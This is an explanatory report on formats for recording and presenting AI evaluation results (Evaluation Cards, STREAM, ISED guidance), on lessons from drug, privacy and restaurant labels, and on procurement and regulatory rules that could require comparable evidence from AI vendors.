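All this depends on recognising when two names refer to the same thing. The software first looks for the exact name in a list of known aliases. If that fails, it ignores capitals and punctuation, so "MMLU-Pro" and "mmlu pro" match. It then removes any ending on a short list, such as those that mark compressed copies. It leaves names that still don't match unchanged for a person to review.

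In the team's checks, the software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. A score is in the right place only if all three are correct. If the errors were independent, that would happen about 66% of the time (0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774). The figure may be higher for the scores people look up, since popular names appear in many records and are easier to get right. But the team refined its rules on the same collection of names, so the software may do worse on new ones.

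A reporting place for buyers could avoid many wrong matches by making testers pick the system and benchmark from a list when they submit a result. That wouldn't help with the many results that volunteers copy from elsewhere.

#### The four signals

Evaluation Cards then adds four automatic notes, called signals, about how far a reader can rely on a result. It gives no grades or pass marks.

The reproducibility signal warns that a setting needed to rerun the test is missing. The version the paper describes does not cover the hardware or the random starting point, so a result without a warning may still be impossible to repeat exactly.

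Completeness is the average score across 28 fields that describe a benchmark and its results. A full field scores 1, an empty one 0, and a field with two of its four parts filled 0.5. A benchmark with 20 full fields, one half-full and seven empty scores 20.5 / 28, or 73%. Every field has the same weight, regardless of how much it matters to a given buyer.

Provenance shows whether a result came from the developer, an outsider or both together, and whether anyone else has reported the same score. It relies on what the tester or contributor declared. It also lists risks that software has linked to the benchmark.

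The comparability signal turns on when scores differ by more than 5% of the scale, either between testers or between set-ups that one tester used. This threshold is too coarse for rare emergencies. If one tester finds that Model B catches 96% of urgent messages and another finds 92%, the signal stays off, even though the hospital would miss 80 urgent messages a year at the first rate and 160 at the second. Reuel and colleagues mention separate thresholds for different metrics as a possible extension, and these seem essential for medical uses.

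### Other formats and official guidance

EvalCards is a different project from the similarly named Evaluation Cards. It proposes a short summary for each model, which the developer would publish wherever people get the model. The draft card lists the languages in which the model has been tested, which is useful because a model may be tested in fewer languages than it was trained on. Alibaba's launch post for the Qwen3 models said that their training covered 119 languages. When Dhar and colleagues traced the benchmarks behind the scores for one of them, Qwen3-4B-Base, they could list only 63 tested languages.

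Dhar and colleagues also want each card to link to a form for challenging its claims, with published deadlines and a named team responsible for replying. They found no such procedure for any of the three models they examined. Their format is preliminary, and they say it still needs testing with developers and readers.

Eval Factsheets, a 2025 proposal by Florian Bordes and colleagues, is another form for documenting evaluations. Reuel and colleagues compared 16 formats and tools and classed Eval Factsheets as a partial reporting framework, with no accompanying store of results.

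The strictest format is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It sets 28 criteria (unrelated to the 28 fields in Evaluation Cards) for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Few hospitals need reports on this subject. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

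Several of the criteria would suit a hospital just as well. A report must include a sample question and indicate whether it is typical. It must also give a human result for comparison, or explain why there isn't one, and describe any serious disagreement over what the results mean. All of this has to be in a single document so that readers don't have to search for it. A human comparison that appears only in the benchmark's original paper gets no credit.

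STREAM also asks testers to state what different scores would show. In one of its examples, a score below 60% on a laboratory quiz is strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, because beginners with a science degree score 60%. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so more tests are needed. For full marks, testers must also report whether they chose these ranges before or after running the test. Testers using a patient-message test could likewise declare in advance, for example, that catching fewer than 90% of urgent messages rules a product out, and that catching more only justifies a local test.

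Government advice is more general. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), is part of a series by members of an international network of government AI institutes. It asks testers to disclose at least the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. It says expectations should be in proportion to a system's possible impact and risk, so a tool that books meeting rooms wouldn't need the record that a message sorter does.

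The network also has a best practice document for automated tests. ISED says its own advice is consistent with that document but also applies to other kinds of test, such as those with human graders. It also recommends margins of error for almost every result.

| | Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards | EvalCards | STREAM | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Kept if the source gives it | Names the model | Required | Required |
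| Use that the test informs | Described for the benchmark, not the product | No field | Required, as a specific threat | Required |
| Margin of error | Optional | No field | Required | For almost all tests |
| Conflicts of interest | Only the tester's relationship to the developer | Only the outside assessor's name | No criterion | Required |
| What score would settle the question | No field | No field | Required | Not mentioned |
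| Item-level results | Optional | No field | One sample question | Share what is safe, hold some back |

"Required" means that a report must include the item to follow the format in full, but all of these formats are voluntary.

### What is missing for a suitability judgement

Evaluation Cards doesn't say whether a score is good enough for a given use. Reuel and colleagues leave this out on purpose, because the answer depends on the use and on local rules. They are right that a database shouldn't give everybody the same verdict.

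A reporting place could record the standards that others have applied, such as the pass mark that Basu and colleagues set for systems working without a clinician. These examples would help a hospital that has never set its own minimum. The record would have to include who chose the standard, when, and for which use. Otherwise buyers might copy a number that made sense only in its original setting.

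Evaluation Cards also have no structured field for leaked test questions. A benchmark's card may mention leaks in a free-text note on limitations, but this doesn't affect the completeness score. Reuel and colleagues call a structured field their most consequential near-term addition. They want it to cover how testers checked for leaks and who had access to sensitive questions.

The field should also have room for two scores, one on public questions and one on questions the testers kept secret. If a model gets 92% of the public questions right and 80% of equally hard secret ones, the difference suggests it had seen the public ones. ISED recommends keeping some questions secret. It also warns that developers can use the public questions to generate similar ones for training, so the secret share may have to be large. Testers still disagree about how large that share should be.

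Some of the most useful evidence wouldn't fit these formats. Evaluation Cards covers only language models, so it has no place for the sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals use. Every Eval Ever works best for text-based tests of a single model, so a trial like the one in Oxford, where the main result was what people decided after talking to a chatbot, would probably fit badly. None of these formats has a dedicated place for failures that buyers discover after purchase, which the next buyer may most want to read about.

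### Sensitive results

Testers may need to keep patients' details, dangerous information and some test questions private. ISED suggests deciding what to share based on who will read it. The public gets enough to understand the result. Governments and other trusted bodies can see more under suitable controls, and the developer may need full details of a weakness to fix it.

When testers withhold the questions, ISED asks them to explain how they built and checked the set, and to add made-up examples if possible. The hospital group could invent a few messages that resemble the real ones in length, language and difficulty.

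A buyer would still have to take the tester's word for the rest, but STREAM offers a way to avoid this. A developer can leave a sensitive detail out of its report without losing points if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute. The developer must disclose this in the report and include a statement from that party about the detail. In the invented record, a university could read a sample of the private messages and confirm that the physicians' labels were reasonable. The public entry would then show what the university checked, as well as that the messages are secret.

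The value of such a statement depends on what the outside party did. "We have seen the data" is much weaker than "we relabelled 200 messages and disagreed on six". The reporting place should therefore list how many cases the outside party checked, what it found, and who paid for the check.

### Who runs the place and corrects it

Evaluation Cards is a volunteer project. Its maintainers can fix a typing error on their own, but a change to the fields or signals needs a written proposal and 21 days of public comment. A steering group of maintainers and at most two outside advisers then decides. Silence counts as agreement, and any member who objects must give reasons and suggest a way forward. Anyone with a stake in a decision, such as an employee of a company whose model it affects, must declare that interest. If a change alters the meaning of a field, the old and new versions run side by side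 for at least 90 days.

Every Eval Ever has similar rules, and it never edits or deletes an accepted record. If a record contains a mistake, the maintainers add a corrected one and link the two. If someone submitted a record in error, it stays in place with a label marking the error. A hospital that has to explain a decision two years later can therefore still show what the record contained at the time.

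Batzner and colleagues describe how a dispute would be handled, although none had arisen when they wrote. If a developer complained that a leaderboard had tested its agent with an outdated harness, the maintainers would keep the result, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developer to submit a new result. They wouldn't decide which result is correct. That is sensible for volunteers who can't rerun tests, but buyers would have to judge for themselves which result to trust. A reporting place that served hospitals would need money to repeat at least the most important disputed tests.

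Neither set of rules includes a way to warn people who have already relied on a result. If the hospital group discovered that its labels for Spanish messages were wrong, every hospital that had bought Model B based on them would need to know. Letting buyers subscribe to a record would solve most of this problem with little effort.

Continuity is a bigger worry. If Evaluation Cards ever has fewer than two active maintainers, it will fix only security problems and errors until more people join. A researcher could tolerate that, but a hospital whose purchasing rules depend on current records could not. A permanent reporting place would therefore need paid staff and a funder other than the companies whose results it publishes.

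### Risks of a single format

One danger Reuel and colleagues see in their own project is that people will mistake completeness for quality, which they admit they can't fully prevent. STREAM has the same weakness, since a report can meet every criterion even if the test behind it is badly flawed. A reporting place for buyers could replace the completeness percentage with a list of blank fields, which would be harder to use in an advertisement.

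A successful database may also crowd out rivals with better formats, because they have little to offer once most testers send their results to one place. The code for Evaluation Cards is open and anyone can run a copy, which helps somewhat. Buyers need a common record format and common names for the systems. Different organisations could then use the same records to run sites for hospitals, banks and cities, each with its own extra fields.

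The third danger is that one idea of a good evaluation becomes fixed. ISED makes the related point that overly rigid formats can encourage people to game them. The fields in Evaluation Cards come largely from a review of 52 papers, and the team warns that this literature leans towards work in English and on the most advanced models. The 12 interviewees it lists work on testing, research or policy, and none has a listed role in choosing systems for a hospital, bank or city. That may be why the site has no category for health and no field for who paid. Anyone can propose a new field, but few procurement officers will have the time or the technical vocabulary to do so. Giving a buyer one of the two outside seats on the steering group would be an easy first step.

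## Presenting results to people without technical training

The invented record for Model B has 17 entries. A hospital committee with ten minutes won't read them all closely, so the page's designer has to decide what the committee sees first. Designers of drug, privacy and restaurant labels have faced the same problem, and researchers have tested some of their solutions. Many of these studies measure whether people understand a label, which is easier to test than whether it improves their choices.

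### The Drug Facts Box

Drug advertisements often leave out how well the drug works, or exaggerate it. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives the example of an advertisement saying that Lipitor "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". The risk over four years fell from 2.8% to 1.5%, a drop of nearly half, but of only 1.3 percentage points. Schwartz and Woloshin propose a one-page table instead, showing how often each good or bad outcome happened to people who took the drug and to people who didn't.

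With their colleague Gilbert Welch, they tested the box in two randomised trials published in 2009. In the first, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which was clearly more effective. A box for each drug accompanied the advertisements for 109 of them, and the other 122 got the standard list of risks. The second trial used two heart drugs. These results come from Wiencke, in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, and from a 2009 report by HealthDay:

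| | With the box | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the more effective heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Knew that it was a lot more effective | 70% | 8% |
| Knew that the two heartburn drugs had similar side effects | 80% | 38% |
| Knew how much a heart drug reduced the risk of a heart attack | 72% | 9% |

The effects are very large, although the choices were hypothetical and the researchers had invented the box. People without the box never saw figures for how well the drugs worked, so the trials tested the information and the table together.

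Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, tested the effect of the table format alone. They gave 2,305 UK adults information about either antibiotics for ear infections or the flu vaccine, with about half getting a table and the rest getting the same facts in prose. The table readers answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, against 69.7% for the prose readers, and the table helped people at every level of education. Most of the advantage had gone six weeks later, when the table readers got 29.8% right and the prose readers 27.7% without the information in front of them.

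The table made no clear difference to what people decided. Of those who saw the table, 63.4% would have recommended the treatment to a relative, compared with 61.3% of those who read the prose. Neither treatment was clearly right or wrong, so the trial can't show whether either group made better decisions. But the result suggests that much of the benefit in the heartburn trial came simply from giving people the figures. A hospital should first check that a page includes the number of missed emergencies, and then consider its layout.

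Some readers misunderstood "out of 100". Of the 1,519 people who left comments, about 8% wrote about the sample size, and many of them thought the researchers had studied only 100 people. Readers could make the same mistake if a page says that a model catches "96 out of 100" urgent messages. "96% (480 of 500)" is safer because 500 is the real number of cases. The extra figures may make the page slightly harder to read, since Schwartz and Woloshin found in a later trial that percentages alone worked as well as percentages with frequencies, and sometimes better, but a buyer needs the count to judge the margin of error.

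Another of their trials, with 2,944 people, is especially relevant to benchmarks. Participants chose between a drug that reduced heart attacks and one that only lowered cholesterol. A brief explanation of the difference raised the share choosing the first drug from 59% to 71%. An explanation about the safety of new drugs raised the share choosing an older drug over an equally effective new one from 34% to 53%.

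Like a cholesterol reading, an exam score may improve without any improvement in the outcome people care about. A reporting page could print a one-sentence warning beside the score, such as "Nobody has shown that this score predicts how well the model sorts patients' messages." The drug trial suggests that this would help some buyers, though 29% of the people who read the trial's explanation still didn't choose the drug that prevented heart attacks.

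### Privacy notices

Some companies have tried to make their privacy policies easier to read by putting a one-screen summary in front of the full text. McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, compared these layered notices with ordinary policies and with a standard report, which software writes in fixed wording from a company's coded answers. In 2008, 749 internet users each read one notice with the company's name removed. One question was whether the notice gave a link for leaving the company's marketing list. Three companies had notices in all three formats:

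| Share who answered correctly | Ordinary policy | Layered notice | Standard report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 18% | 91% |
| IBM | 29% | 19% | 71% |
| O'Reilly | 93% | 92% | 79% |

The standard report was the most consistent, but O'Reilly's short, readable policy beat it. The formats also differed in content. Microsoft's and IBM's ordinary policies and IBM's layered notice lacked the link that the question asked about, so the right answer for those was "no". Most readers didn't notice that the link was missing, although some may have answered "does not say" and meant the same thing. A page about an AI model should therefore print "not tested" in full, because readers may not notice a missing line.

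People with layered notices also did worst on the easiest question, whether the website used cookies. Overall, 91% of people got this right, but only 78% of those with layered notices did. IBM's summary mentioned only that readers could turn cookies off in their browser, and few people seem to have opened the full policy to check. People with layered notices answered faster than those with ordinary policies, so a summary can save time and still leave readers with the wrong answer.

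Several of the same researchers later designed a "nutrition label" for privacy, and Apple introduced privacy labels for phone apps in 2020. App developers supply the information for Apple's labels themselves, so a label can be clear but wrong. The same is true of a vendor's answers on an AI FactSheet.

### Restaurant grades and hospital report cards

In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen, customers had responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20%. The study became a model for publishing information well, and nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades.

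The fall in admissions probably had another cause. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. The longer record shows a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California that peaked around 1994, so admissions were already falling before grading began. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect.

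Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They found that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but not significantly relative to the rest of Southern California. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, a response to that reply, adds two earlier years of data and finds no evidence that grades affected admissions. The critics' case is stronger because the outbreak explains why admissions also fell in places without new grades.

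Hygiene grades may well change where people eat without making them any healthier. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on how customers respond to inspection scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp displayed San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A simple warning on the worst ones cut purchase intentions by a further 9%. It probably helped that the warning appeared where people were already choosing a restaurant.

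A grade is useful only if the inspection behind it is reliable. Ho's *Fudging the nudge* found grade inflation in San Diego's restaurant inspections and erratic grading in New York's, where scores depended heavily on the inspector. Ho and colleagues also cite a study in which school grades affected house prices at first but lost influence because they varied so much by chance. An AI grade based on a few dozen test cases could easily vary by chance too.

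Voluntary grades cause another problem, because people who assume that a missing grade is a bad one may avoid some of the best options. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues studied an Arizona county where restaurants could decide whether to have their grades posted online. Only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade, and the best A-grade restaurants were less likely to post than weaker A-grade ones. The researchers think some of the best restaurants withheld their grades to signal confidence.

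Report cards can also change whom an organisation serves. Ho and colleagues cite a 2003 study by David Dranove and others, which concluded that report cards on heart surgery did more harm than good because of how hospitals selected patients. In an invented example, a hospital operates on 80 low-risk patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 high-risk patients, of whom 10% die. Its overall death rate is 2.8%. If it turns away half of the high-risk patients, the rate drops to 2.0%, although its surgeons are no better. The ten patients turned away have to find another hospital or go without surgery.

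### Studies of AI displays

Evaluation Cards shows the same records in a default summary view and a research view. The research view might show that two scores differ by 0.07 and list the settings that differed, while the summary view gives a caveat in plain words. If settings are missing, readers of the summary view see a statement that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. The summary view also has three short notes on each benchmark, covering what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and who it is for.

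Reuel and colleagues based these views partly on interviews held between February and April 2026. Their paper gives the number of interviewees as 12 in some places and ten in others, and its table lists 12. Seven had technical jobs, mostly testing models. The other five worked on policy, and three of them also did technical work. The researchers recruited all the interviewees through their own networks, and seven of the 12 were in North America. Every policy interviewee said that people in policy need clear conclusions because they have little time to piece together technical details.

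The interviewees also tried the site, and their feedback was mostly positive. One called it "better than all of these other means" of reviewing results, and another said it saved a "huge" amount of time. These comments are useful feedback on the design but weak evidence that it works, because the interviewees were talking to people who had built the site and the interview guide didn't ask them to choose a model for a job. The team plans more systematic usability tests.

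Plain language can also change what a measure means. The completeness score, for example, covers only a benchmark's documentation. EvalEval's *A Guide for Everyone*, which explains the site to the public, describes this score as "Did they test the things that matter", including safety and fairness. A well-documented mathematics benchmark could score 93% without testing safety. A committee member who had read only the guide might think the model had passed nearly every important test.

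Brooks and colleagues propose plain-language cards for policymakers, but these have a different weakness. Their rewritten description of Llama 3.1 explains that the model predicts text from relationships between words. It is easier to read than Meta's version, but a hospital still couldn't tell from it whether the model could sort messages.

The model card for a widely used image model warned that its training data might contain disturbing pictures, and said that a filter "strongly reduces the chance" of seeing them. In a check of 3,000 captioned images, the filter had caught four of the 12 harmful ones. A buyer without technical training can understand "four of 12", and it gives a very different impression from the card's wording.

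A 2022 study by Crisan and colleagues explored interactive model cards with 30 experts and non-experts. *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like*, an article from tairc, presents the study as a source of design ideas, not as proof that one interface suits everyone.

Neither Reuel and colleagues nor Brooks and colleagues report an experiment on whether their displays lead people to choose a better model. Researchers could test this by giving hospital managers and procurement officers the same test results in different displays and asking them to choose a model for a stated job. In some cases, the right answer should be to buy none of the models. If 50% chose correctly with one display and 65% with another, the experiment would need about 170 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

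### Four ways to show the same results

| Display | What it makes easy | What it hides | How a reporter can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | Comparing many models quickly | Which errors a model makes, and how much each one counts | Improve whatever raises the grade most cheaply |
| Profile of several scores | Seeing strengths and weaknesses | Which score matters most for the job | Add flattering scores and leave out bad ones |
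| Pass or fail against a stated use | Ruling out unsuitable models | How narrowly a model passed, and who set the mark | Narrow the stated use until the model passes |
| Summary with details behind it | Reading at different depths | Anything outside the summary | Put bad news in the details |

#### One grade

A single grade depends on how its designer weights the scores behind it. For Model A (90% sensitivity, 97% specificity) and Model B (96% and 90%), a simple average puts A ahead, 93.5 to 93. If sensitivity counts for three-quarters of the grade, B leads, 94.5 to 91.75. If every average from 90 to 100 earned the top letter grade, both models would get it, even though Model A misses two and a half times as many urgent messages as Model B.

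Simple symbols influence people's choices. McDonald and colleagues cite an experiment in which shoppers who saw a single icon summarising each website's privacy practices were willing to pay slightly more to buy from sites that protected their privacy better. But a grade can also steer buyers to the wrong model if it weights criteria in a way that doesn't suit the job. Grades work best when nearly everyone wants the same thing, as diners want a clean kitchen, whereas hospitals, banks and cities want different things from the same model.

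#### A profile of several scores

A profile leaves the buyer to decide how much each result matters. People without technical training can read a fairly detailed one. In an early test of the Drug Facts Box, participants answered about four in five questions correctly from a table with nine rows and two columns. Choosing a model is harder, though, and a committee may just count the rows in which each model does best. A model that leads on speed, cost, writing style and general knowledge would then beat one that leads only on catching emergencies.

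A vendor that chooses the rows in its own results table can make its model look better by adding tests that the model does well on. The organisation that publishes the reports should therefore fix the rows for each type of use and keep them in the same order for every model.

#### Pass or fail against a stated use

This display answers the buyer's question most directly, but it doesn't show whether a model passed narrowly or comfortably. It also gives vendors a reason to do what the hospitals in the heart surgery study did. In the invented test, Model B caught 96% of urgent messages, so it would fail if the pass mark were 97%. But it caught just over 97% of the urgent messages in English, so the vendor could change the stated use to "sorting messages in English" and pass without improving the software.

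The narrower claim would be true, and helpful to a clinic where everybody writes in English, but it would mislead a hospital that saw a green tick and didn't read the stated use. Evaluation reports should therefore list the excluded groups beside the verdict, in the same size of type.

#### A summary with details behind it

A layered report suits a committee whose members differ in time and expertise. Few readers seem to go past the first layer, so it has to contain anything that could change the decision. The tairc article recommends that the summary include the main finding, the most important limitation and the decision that the evidence can support.

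Developers are unlikely to write this summary well themselves. The article cites a 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, which found that test results, limitations and environmental impact were among the sections developers completed least often. Fixed rules for the summary would make it harder for them to hide a weakness.

### A first page for the hospital

The hospital could combine these displays by entering its own requirements on the site. The site would then compare them with the stored record and show something like this for Model B:

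| Requirement | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Catches at least 95% of urgent messages | 96% (480 of 500) | Unclear: the true figure could be 94% |
| Raises at most 20 alerts a day | About 32 | No |
| Catches at least 95% of urgent messages in Spanish | 88% (53 of 60) | No |
| Catches at least 95% of urgent messages about children | Not tested | Unknown |

The site gives no overall grade here, and the vendor cannot influence which rows appear. A bank or a city would see different rows from the same database. To estimate the number of alerts, the site would also need to know how many messages the hospital has. Each result should link to the full record, where the hospital's technical staff can check the settings and who ran the test.

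The page also has to work for people with disabilities. If the table is only a picture, for example, a blind committee member using a screen reader can't find out which result belongs to which requirement.

Before launch, the site's designers should try the page on nurses, managers and procurement officers who had no part in building it. They could ask each person which requirements Model B fails, which one nobody has tested, and whether the hospital should buy it. If many people say the hospital should buy it, the page needs more work.

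## Who could require reports in one form

The hospital's page for Model B has an empty row for messages about children. The vendor could run another test to fill the row, but nobody can require that without a law or a contract.

### Why vendors hold back

Testing is expensive. ARC Prize spent about $45,000 on two runs of one model on one benchmark, and a developer that publishes such results has to repeat the work for each new version.

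Publishing evaluation results also carries much more legal risk than making a vague promise such as "tireless" support. If a vendor states that its product catches 96% of urgent messages and a hospital finds that it catches 85%, the hospital may argue that the vendor misled it. A list of known failures could help an injured patient's lawyer show that the vendor knew about a fault.

A common form would add another worry, because even the product with the best average will probably come last on some row, and competitors' sales staff will show that row to customers.

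Competition pushes developers to publish many scores in their launch posts, because customers and the press expect them. But each developer picks the tests and settings that suit its own model, so competition doesn't make the scores comparable. Competition should work better when a large customer asks every bidder for the same result, or when an outside tester will publish the result anyway.

### When silence looks bad

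In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that sellers will reveal their quality without a law requiring it. Suppose five vendors have run the same test and know that their products catch 98%, 94%, 90%, 86% and 82% of urgent messages. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 90%, so the two best vendors gain by publishing. Buyers then expect the other three to average 86%, so the vendor with 90% publishes too. They then expect the last two to average 84%, so the vendor with 86% publishes. Buyers can then infer that the one vendor that hasn't published has the lowest score.

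The argument holds only if buyers notice which vendors are silent and draw the right conclusion. If buyers keep assuming 90% for any product without a score, the vendors with 86% and 82% do better by staying silent. A vendor that published 88% could lose a sale to the one that withheld its 82%.

Alert buyers can be misled too if they don't know whether a silent vendor has run the test. Suppose there are 100 vendors and only 20 have tested their products, four at each of the five levels. The untested products also average 90%. If the eight vendors with poor results say nothing, the average for all 88 silent products is:

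(80 × 90 + 8 × 84) / 88 = 89.5

A buyer who reasons perfectly will therefore expect 89.5% from a product that catches 82%. AI buyers are often in this position because published results rarely include the reason for a blank. Some buyers may not notice the blank, like the readers of the privacy notices.

Requiring vendors to state whether they have run the test would restore much of the pressure to publish the results. Some vendors would be tempted to write "not tested" instead of reporting a bad result, so a buyer or regulator must be able to hold them accountable for a false answer.

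### What the existing rules cover

Most laws written specifically for the most advanced models deal with catastrophic risk, such as help with building weapons. A hospital needs to know whether a model is fit for a particular use, and that information comes mainly from purchasing rules, product law and health-software rules.

| Rule | What vendors or developers must provide | Who receives it | Is there a fixed form? | Is it public? | Can a buyer compare two models for a job? |
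|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal purchasing clause | Notice of harmful changes, and access for the government's own tests | The agency | No | No | Yes, if it runs the same test on both |
| White House budget office memo | Model cards with benchmark scores | The agency | No | If the developer publishes the cards | Only if the cards report the same tests |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy, limits and intended purpose | The organisation using the system | Fixed topics, but not fixed tests | Partly | Only if the tests match |
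| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical details, capabilities and limits | Companies building on the model | Fixed topics | No | No |
| US health-software rule | 31 facts about a predictive tool | The hospital | Fixed list, but not fixed tests | No | Partly |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Plans for catastrophic risks, and incident reports | The public and the state | No | Partly | No |
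| White House Accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Not settled | Standards due in January 2027 | Not settled | No |
| OECD's Hiroshima framework | Answers about a company's risk practices | The OECD | Common questions | Yes | No |

### US federal purchasing

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys products and services for much of the US federal government. Its clause on language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's standard agreements. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued the clause as a policy ahead of formal rulemaking,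 so its terms may still change.

A contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that makes the model less truthful, worsens its performance or weakens its safeguards. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm it found (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice may come after the product has got worse. The invented hospital receives about 38 urgent messages a week. If Model B's sensitivity fell from 96% to 80%, the product could miss about six more of them in those seven days, as well as any it had missed before the contractor identified the change.

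For planned replacements, the clause also requires a contractor to make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. In 30 days the hospital would receive about 164 urgent messages, fewer than the 234 it needs for its larger test, so it would also have to use stored messages. Contractors often don't control the timing. When another company retires the underlying model, the contractor must pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to offer the successor as soon as it can.

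The most useful contract term for comparing products is the right to test, which lets the government run its own automated benchmarks on the product as its staff use it. An agency with two products under contract could give both the same questions. Other buyers would benefit only if agencies shared the results.

Zava recommends that private buyers copy this structure, but warns them not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power. A small hospital doesn't have that power, but it could still ask for the right to test and for notice of changes, which cost the vendor less than a new evaluation would.

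Agencies also need evidence before they sign a contract. GSA says federal staff can use its USAi platform to try models before making procurement decisions. According to NIST, GSA is also working with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on guidelines for testing systems before use and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. Common guidelines could make one agency's results useful to another.

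#### The budget office's memo

A separate memo from the White House budget office, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), is mainly about keeping political bias out of the models that agencies buy, but it also requires agencies to ask vendors for documents. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) lists these documents, which include an acceptable use policy, user guides, and model or system cards with benchmark scores.

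The list doesn't name the benchmarks, so one vendor can comply with a score from a law exam and another with a score from a coding test. Government Executive (2025) quotes the memo's explanation that sources closer to the original developer generally have more information, so a reseller may have little to offer.

Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo does tell agencies to update those contracts where practicable, and before using any option to extend them, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Self-evaluation is the more serious problem for a buyer comparing products, because a vendor asked for "benchmark scores" can choose its best ones.

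### State and city contracts

US states and cities buy many of the systems used in healthcare, education and criminal justice, but their contracts rarely require evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) examines AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classes 77% of the provisions as boilerplate and finds that 5.3% deal with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These are shares of provisions, so they don't show how many contracts lack a transparency term or how strong the existing terms are. Some of the contracts last a decade or more, so a state that leaves out testing may have to wait years to add it.

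Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari want states to make vendor fact sheets a condition of winning and renewing contracts. That would stop vendors from ignoring the form, but it wouldn't prevent the empty answers that Kuehnert and colleagues found in completed AI FactSheets, so a state would also have to treat marketing copy as a missing answer.

The *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics is a partial step towards requiring reports in one form. Its form has staff tick whether the vendor supplied "performance metrics and results" and whether these are adequate for the state's use. The second question requires staff to judge the results, which is better than only filing them. But two vendors with very different results could get the same ticks, so the state would also have to record the figures to compare vendors.

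States can also give small buyers more power through cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract that other states and local governments can adopt. If that contract required every vendor to run the same test and share the counts, a small town would get comparable results without negotiating for them. Kim and Kesari warn that this arrangement can also lock many places into bad terms, so the lead state would need advice from people who know the work.

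### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a report on whether a system is fit for a particular use. Its high-risk category covers systems that judge people's creditworthiness, decide who is eligible for public benefits or sort emergency patients. A bank's or city's system could easily fall into that category, and a hospital's message sorter might.

Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must give deployers (the organisations that use it) instructions that state its intended purpose, its accuracy and the conditions that could reduce it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Providers must enter most systems of these kinds, with their instructions, in an EU database, much of which is meant to be public. A hospital could therefore look up a rival product's stated accuracy without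 asking the vendor.

Providers still choose the measure and the test cases. One might report accuracy on tidy messages written by doctors, while another reports sensitivity on real messages. The Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but doesn't require providers to use a common one. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Buyers therefore need to check which date applies to their system.

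The Act has different rules for general-purpose models, which other companies build into products. Developers must give those companies enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. The minimum, listed in Annex XII, includes the model's intended tasks, licence, inputs and outputs, and some facts about its training data, but not test results. Developers of the most capable models must document their evaluation results for the Commission's AI Office, but the Act doesn't entitle buyers to see them. The vendor of a high-risk message sorter may therefore have to state the product's accuracy without a clear right to see the underlying model's test results.

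### US health software

The US health IT office, ONC, certifies electronic record software. Since January 2025, a US rule called HTI-1 has required companies that supply predictive tools with certified software to give users 31 facts about each tool. These include its intended use, the uses to avoid, how the developer checked it for fairness, and how well it worked on test data. A hospital can compare two tools' lists to see which developer had its tool tested on patients from elsewhere.

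A hospital may be unable to compare the models any further, because the rule doesn't set a common measure or group of patients. A developer can also say that results from outside data aren't available. The rule would apply to Epic's sepsis model, which Epic supplies with its own record software, but a hospital that buys a message sorter from an unrelated company may get no list.

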